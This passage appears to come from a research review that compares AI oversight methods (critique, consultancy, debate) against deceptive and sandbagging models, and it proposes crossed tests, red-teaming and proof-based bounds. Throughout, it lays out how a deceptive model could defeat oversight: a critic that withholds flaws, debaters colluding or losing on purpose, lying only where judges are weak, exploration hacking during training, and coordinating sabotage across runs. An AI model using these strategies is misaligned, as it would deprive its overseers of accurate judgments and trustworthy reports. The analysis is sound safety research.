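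Other evidence on probes is mixed. In the auditing game, a deception probe correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, although the red team had not told that model to lie. It also raised false alarms over odd behavior in benign models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues showing that probes vary from model to model and generalize poorly across types of deception.

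Models instructed to mislead can also do it clumsily. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told their generator to give wrong answers, it made unexplained leaps in logic and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training the generator on the judge's approval overrode this instruction. Similarly, a critic told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for opposing them ended up behaving just like one told to attack. A prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave once training rewards something else.

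A small model told to underperform may not use its knowledge of the right answers to do so. People who fake memory loss sometimes score below chance on multiple-choice tests because they recognize the right answers and avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform instead favored certain answer positions. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B put 58 percent of its answers on two of the options. A detector that learned to spot this pattern would detect a crude way of following the instruction, and a more capable model that concealed its knowledge might not show the pattern.

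Taylor and colleagues found that sandbaggers were harder to detect when the red team trained them on a weaker model's real answers than on answers from a model told to underperform. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* therefore treats prompted sandbagging as a test of a narrower question, whether evaluators using few resources can detect a model already known to be underperforming on purpose.

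These objections matter less for measuring *w*, because a judge who reads only the answer and the arguments sees the same words whether the model is bluffing, playing a role or honestly mistaken. But a rate measured with an instructed model will usually underestimate the rate for a model that has trained against that judge and learned which errors the judge misses.

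## Representing one deceptive model under every method

A deceptive model could write an answer, criticize one or argue about one in a debate, and it would behave differently in each role. If researchers test critique against one kind of deceiver and debate against another, they can't tell which method is safer. To compare the methods fairly, they need to decide what the same deceptive model would do under each method.

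### Four games with four adversaries

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to put different forms of oversight on one scale. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the oversight. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it fails on one chosen input, and the Guard has to notice the change. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and the Guard plays its monitor. In Debate, the Guard is the judge and both debaters are Houdinis.

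Elasky and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models. They report the highest success rate for Debate, at 51.7 percent, followed by 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames.

That ranking is weaker than it looks. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random wins half of the debates, while random players almost never win the other games. If a judge knew the answer in some debates and guessed in the rest, a success rate of 51.7 percent would mean the judge knew the answer in only 3.4 percent of debates. This correction is rough, but it would move debate from first place to last.

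The adversaries also differ between games. In a debate, one of the two Houdinis argues for the truth, so it helps the judge. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini that can't produce a working backdoor in five attempts loses even if the Guard would have missed one. More capable Houdinis did better at this game because they produced more working backdoors, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. The Guard's success rate therefore depends partly on how hard the programming is. Engels and colleagues treat collusion between debaters as out of scope, so the high score for debate assumes that the two Houdinis really oppose each other.

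### What a deceptive policy has to specify

A policy is a rule for how a model behaves in each situation. To use the same deceptive policy under every method, experimenters have to decide five things about it.

| Property | What the experimenter decides | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which right answers and which flaws the model knows | A model can't deliberately hide a flaw it hasn't noticed |
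| Aim | Whether it wants a wrong answer accepted or only wants to withhold good work | It may argue for an error or simply keep quiet |
| Timing | On which questions it misbehaves | This sets the error share, which can differ between methods |
| Knowledge of the judge | Whether it has no information, a description of the judge, or practice against the judge | Practice helps it predict what the judge will accept |
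| Copies | Whether other instances of the model share its aim | A critic or opponent may secretly be an ally |

In most experiments, researchers decide when the model lies by assigning it wrong answers. If the model chooses when to lie, the ranking of two oversight methods can reverse. Suppose there are 100 questions. Judges using method A would accept the model's best wrong answer 90 percent of the time on 10 questions and 10 percent of the time on the other 90. Judges using method B would accept it 60 percent of the time on 50 questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest. Method A would do better if the model lied on every question, with judges accepting 18 percent of the wrong answers compared with 40 percent under B, but worse if the model lied only on the 10 questions where it was most likely to succeed, with 90 percent accepted compared with 60 percent.

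If an experimenter assigns a wrong answer to every question, the false acceptance rate *w* is 0.18 for method A and 0.40 for method B, so A looks safer. But if the model lies only when it has at least an 80 percent chance of success, it lies on 10 questions under A, getting about 9 falsehoods accepted, and never lies under B. If it lies whenever its chance is at least 50 percent, it still gets about 9 falsehoods accepted under A but gets 30 accepted under B.

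For a model like this, *w* alone is a poor measure of safety, because the oversight method also affects how often the model lies. A better measure is the number of accepted falsehoods per 100 questions, which is 100 × *e* × *w*, where *e* is the error share.

### The same policy in each role

Suppose a model can identify the security hole in the "/safedir" function but tries to get the judge to accept the function anyway. It was trained against this judge, and its copies have the same goal.

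Under **critique**, the model writes the function and a copy reviews it. The copy can fail to mention the hole, or distract the judge with many trivial complaints. When the model has a reason to get correct code rejected, the copy can report bugs that don't exist.

Under **consultancy**, a coin flip determines which function the model defends. It argues as well as it can for the flawed function, but argues badly for the sound one so that the judge will choose the flawed one. Published experiments usually omit the deliberately bad arguments, because their consultants also try to win when assigned the right answer. In the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, judges accepted right answers 88 percent of the time, and their overall accuracy was 74 percent. If deliberately bad arguments had cut that acceptance rate to 50 percent, accuracy would have fallen to 55 percent.

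Under **open consultancy**, the model chooses the flawed function and defends it. In training, the model loses some reward by doing this whenever the truth is easier to defend.

Under **debate**, one copy of the model defends the flawed function and the other defends the sound one. The second copy argues weakly so that the first copy wins. After hearing both sides, the judge may be more confident in the verdict than after hearing only one.

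In proposer-critic debate, the second copy can simply endorse the code.

### Hostile generators with honest critics

Many experiments include a hostile or deceptive answer but assume that the model helping the judge is honest. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors hid bugs in code, while the critic had been trained to find them. In debates with assigned answers, the debater assigned the right answer tries to win. The judge therefore faces a hostile model alone in consultancy but has an honest model opposing it in debate. Some of debate's advantage in these studies comes from that second model being honest.

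*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* comes closer than most studies to using one adversary under several methods. It uses a simplified version of the word game CodeNames, in which a language model gives a one-word clue and a program guesses the words closest to it in meaning. The model's true score is the number of good words the program guesses before it picks a bad one. A deliberately flawed overseer, also a program, judges how good the clue is.

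Without help, the overseer estimates the score itself. In consultancy, the clue-giving model lists the words its clue is meant to suggest, and the overseer decides whether the program will guess them all. In critique, a second model can claim that the program would pick a particular bad word first. The researchers trained the clue-giving model under each method, with and without an extra reward for fooling the flawed overseer in ways that would not fool a flawless one.

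The table shows the true score with and without this adversarial reward. A larger drop means the model found more ways to get bad clues past the overseer.

| Overseer's flaw | No help | Consultancy | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores two of the four bad words | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Underestimates how well two bad words match the clue | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

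Critique was the most robust method. Its robustness to the first flaw follows from its design, because the critic looks for the bad words and it no longer matters that the overseer ignores some of them. But only the model giving the clues received the adversarial reward. A critic with the same aim could have removed this protection by not reporting the bad words that the overseer ignored.

A hostile critic may also be worse than no critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revised its answers after reading a weaker model's critiques. Helpful critiques improved the answers, but misleading ones could make them worse than they would have been without a critique. This is only indirect evidence, because a judge gives a verdict rather than revising its own work.

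In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They recommend testing for this advantage before deployment, but a critic could pass the test and then withhold flaws once deployed.

### Sandbagging in each role

In every role, a sandbagging model's behavior resembles an ordinary failure.

| Role | What the sandbagging model does | Honest failure that looks the same |
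|---|---|---|
| Answer generator | Withholds a right answer it knows | Not knowing the answer |
| Critic | Withholds a flaw it has noticed | Missing the flaw |
| Consultant | Defends a right answer below its ability | Explaining badly |
| Debater with the right answer | Loses on purpose | Overlooking the best evidence |

Measuring the judge's accuracy can't detect the first kind of sandbagging. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but answers only 60 correctly, and the judge accepts those 60 answers and rejects the other 40. The judge is 100 percent accurate, yet 30 right answers are missing. Experimenters therefore also have to count the right answers each method obtains and compare that number with how many the model gets right when it tries.

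The useful measure for a critic is the share of noticed flaws that it reports. Experimenters can measure this if they build the sandbagging critic themselves, for example with a password that makes it reveal every flaw it noticed. Without this measure, a critic's failure to report a flaw is weak evidence of bad intent, because honest critics also miss many flaws.

Sandbagging by a critic is sometimes easier to defeat than sandbagging by a generator, because the critic has to hide the flaw every time. If it names the real flaw in 1 percent of its attempts, 300 critiques have a 95 percent chance of including it. This only works if the judge can check each objection. If 1 percent of the critiques of correct code contained a convincing false alarm, 300 critiques would produce about three of them, and the judge would reject the correct code too. A generator that occasionally gives the right answer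 helps less, because the judge can't tell which answer is right.

### Why assigned opposition isn't enough

A debater might lose on purpose even though, in debate training, one debater's gain is the other's loss. Roger warns in *Open consultancy* that giving two models opposite sides doesn't make them want to beat each other, because training strengthens only winning arguments that they have already tried. Training therefore can't strengthen a debater's best argument if the debater never tries it.

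How much this matters depends on how consistently the model holds back. Suppose a debater takes part in 10,000 practice debates. If it uses the strong argument once in every 1,000 debates, training will have about 10 examples to reinforce. If it uses the argument once in every 10 million debates, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the argument will never come up in training.

Roger expects training to eventually stop the model from losing on purpose, but possibly too late if a few bad decisions could cause a catastrophe. Debate and open consultancy share this weakness, so it is no reason to prefer open consultancy.

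Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that debate training could cap the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong, provided the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training.

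The argument has four steps. Training has to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing its strategy. The answers at that equilibrium have to be mostly correct. The error rate has to stay low after deployment, which the researchers hope to achieve by continuing the training. The system has to be used in a setting where errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

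Deliberate losing undermines the first step, since debaters that both avoid certain strong arguments could settle into a stable pattern that only looks like an equilibrium. This is a form of exploration hacking, in which a model changes what it tries during training to influence the result. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial rewards. They suggest, for instance, using the best of many attempts by a trusted model to estimate how well a debater should be able to do. They say they don't yet know how to get such guarantees and call this a major gap.

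In experiments on exploration hacking, Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning. They found that monitors could detect these models and that fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities. This is somewhat encouraging, but the researchers already knew which abilities the models were hiding. It is harder to show that a debater withheld an argument when nobody else knows the argument exists.

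Two other parts of the safety case depend on whether copies share aims. People can't judge every debate, so a model trained to imitate human judgments would judge most of them. Buhl and colleagues note that this model could misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

The limit on harm also assumes that separate runs of the agent don't coordinate. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1 percent of them are bad, so each run has about 10 bad actions. If successful sabotage takes 50, one run isn't enough, but ten runs that could build on each other's work would have about 100.

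Measuring average accuracy is a poor way to detect deliberate losing. Suppose judges are right in 84 percent of debates when both sides try to win. The debater with the right answer then starts trying to lose in one debate out of 100, and judges are right in only 20 percent of those. Average accuracy falls by 0.64 percentage points. An experimenter would need more than 50,000 debates in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, even though the debates the model chooses to lose could be the ones that matter most.

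### A crossed test

A crossed test would run every method on the same answers, with both honest and hostile helpers. Elasky and colleagues have run consultancy and debate on shared answers, but only with models meant to give correct answers.

The first step is to build a fixed pool of answers to one set of questions. It needs five kinds of answer:

- right answers
- natural errors
- inserted errors
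- wrong answers written by a model trained to get them accepted
- wrong answers from a sandbagging model

All five should cover the same questions, so that differences in subject or difficulty don't affect the comparison. Each wrong answer also needs a description of its flaw, so that researchers can check whether a judge rejected it for the right reason. The annotated errors in *FindTheFlaws* could be a starting point, and Recchia and colleagues propose using them in studies of critique, debate and prover-verifier games.

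In the second step, judges assess each answer under seven conditions. In one, they have no help. In the other six, they have critique, consultancy or debate, each run once with an honest helper and once with a hostile one. An honest helper tries to lead the judge to the right verdict, and a hostile helper to the wrong one. An honest consultant would therefore admit a flaw it knew about. In debate, the helper is the model opposing the answer. Models prompted to deceive often do so clumsily, so experimenters should train the hostile helpers against the judge.

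Five kinds of answer and seven conditions make 35 cells. Judging 200 answers of each kind under every condition would take 7,000 verdicts, and a false acceptance rate of about 0.30 in one cell would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No help and critique with an honest critic, on the same wrong answers | The benefit of having someone point out flaws |
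| Critique and debate, both with an honest helper | The effect of letting someone defend the answer |
| Honest and hostile helper, under the same method | How much the method depends on the helper's honesty |
| Natural errors and errors written to deceive, under the same method | How much harder deliberate deception makes the judge's task |
| Sandbagged answers and natural errors, under the same method | Whether answers from a model that is holding back look different to the judge |
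| Right answers with an honest and a hostile helper | How often false alarms or poor arguments make judges reject good work |

A fixed pool can't fully represent open consultancy, because the model no longer chooses the answer. Once the answer is fixed, open consultancy differs from ordinary consultancy only in what the judge knows about how the answer was chosen. Experimenters could test the effect of that knowledge separately.

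The methods also need equal resources. In the CodeNames experiment, each training step took about twice as much computation for critique as for consultancy, because there were two models to train. A consultant given as much computation as critique uses could write several drafts and pick the best. Judges should get the same amount of time under each method, since a debate takes longer to read than a single critique.

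Experimenters should report *a* or *w* for every cell before averaging anything. Suppose *w* is 0.20 for critique with an honest critic and 0.80 with a hostile one, and 0.50 for consultancy with either kind of consultant. Both methods average 0.50, but critique is better whenever the chance of a hostile critic is below one half.

Even that calculation assumes that the critic's honesty is unrelated to the generator's. If the critic is a copy of the generator and one is hostile, the other probably is too. Many existing studies measure the case of a hostile generator and an honest critic, which is mostly irrelevant when the critic is a copy. That case matters when the critic is a separate model that developers have good reason to trust.

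### When the generator adapts to the method

A fixed pool keeps the errors the same under every method, but a deceptive generator would adapt its errors to the method. In an invented example, the pool contains ten equally common kinds of error. Critique always catches nine and never the tenth, while consultancy catches each kind half the time. On the pool, *w* is 0.10 for critique and 0.50 for consultancy. A generator that learned to make only the tenth kind of error would raise *w* to 1 for critique and leave it at 0.50 for consultancy.

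The crossed test therefore needs a second stage, in which a red team searches for the strongest adversary against each method. The CodeNames experiment did this on a small scale by training the clue-giving model separately under each method. It also shows how much the result can depend on the strength of the search.

The researchers also tested a simple search that sampled eight clues and kept the one with the highest reward. When the overseer ignored two bad words, the adversarial reward lowered the search's true score from 2.16 to 1.12 without help and to 1.09 with consultancy. Consultancy had looked much more robust against a trained language model, whose score fell only from 2.70 to 2.35. Under critique, the search's score stayed at 3.07 with the first overseer, but it fell from 2.25 to 1.16 with an overseer that underestimated how well bad words matched the clue, a flaw that critique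 doesn't correct.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* suggests that the search may have exploited random quirks in the program that guessed the words. Even so, the difference is a reason not to call a method robust just because one adversary failed to exploit it. The language models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are far weaker than current models.

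The red team also has to control every model that might be deceptive. If it controls the generator but not the critic, the comparison favors critique by assuming an honest critic, as the CodeNames experiment did. For debate, the red team should control both debaters and try to get wrong answers accepted while the debaters still appear to compete.

Red-teaming estimates the worst case better than the crossed test does, but explains it less well. Each method faces different errors, so experimenters can't easily tell whether a high *w* comes from the method itself or from a more successful search. Giving each red team the same budget helps, but some methods may take longer to exploit. If the red team relies on a deceptive model, that model could also hold back its best attacks and make the method look safer than it is.

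### Bounds that hold for any generator

A mathematical proof can set an upper bound on how often a judge accepts falsehoods, without anyone having to find the strongest adversary. Such proofs need assumptions about the task, the judge or the other models.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit for a person questioning a single model. Their example is an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and then checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails. The model can't influence which requirements the organizer checks.

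Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes one correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. The highest probability that a false claim passes in practice is then

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

A running total starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The person accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen limit on false acceptance. A limit of 5 percent requires a total of 20. The limit applies to each false claim separately, so a model can't get around it by choosing when to lie.

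The number of checks needed for this guarantee depends on the task. Suppose the person performs each check correctly 99 percent of the time, and an honest model responds adequately 99 percent of the time. If every false claim violates at least a fifth of the requirements, 14 passed checks are enough, and the theory guarantees that the person will accept a true claim at least 75 percent of the time.

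But if a false claim might violate only one requirement in 100, the person needs 302 passed checks. The guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims then falls to 0.2 percent, because each check is another chance for an honest mistake. It would be easier to check all 100 requirements once, but for many questions nobody can write a complete list of requirements.

Another proof, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), covers a form of debate designed to address obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If the argument is obfuscated, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show which of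 them is wrong.

The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can win only if its argument is also stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

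This guarantee holds for any prover, but only if the estimator is trying to win. An estimator that shared the prover's aim could assign high probabilities to false claims. Buhl and colleagues base their safety case on this form of debate, so they still need evidence that neither model is holding back. The guarantee for the conference schedule doesn't have this weakness, because the person does the checks without relying on a second model.

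A successful red-team attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case *w*, and a proof gives an upper bound. If a red team gets 30 percent of its falsehoods past one method and a proof limits another to 5 percent, the second method is safer on tasks where the proof's assumptions hold. Two methods that have only been red-teamed are harder to rank, because someone may later find a stronger attack on either one.
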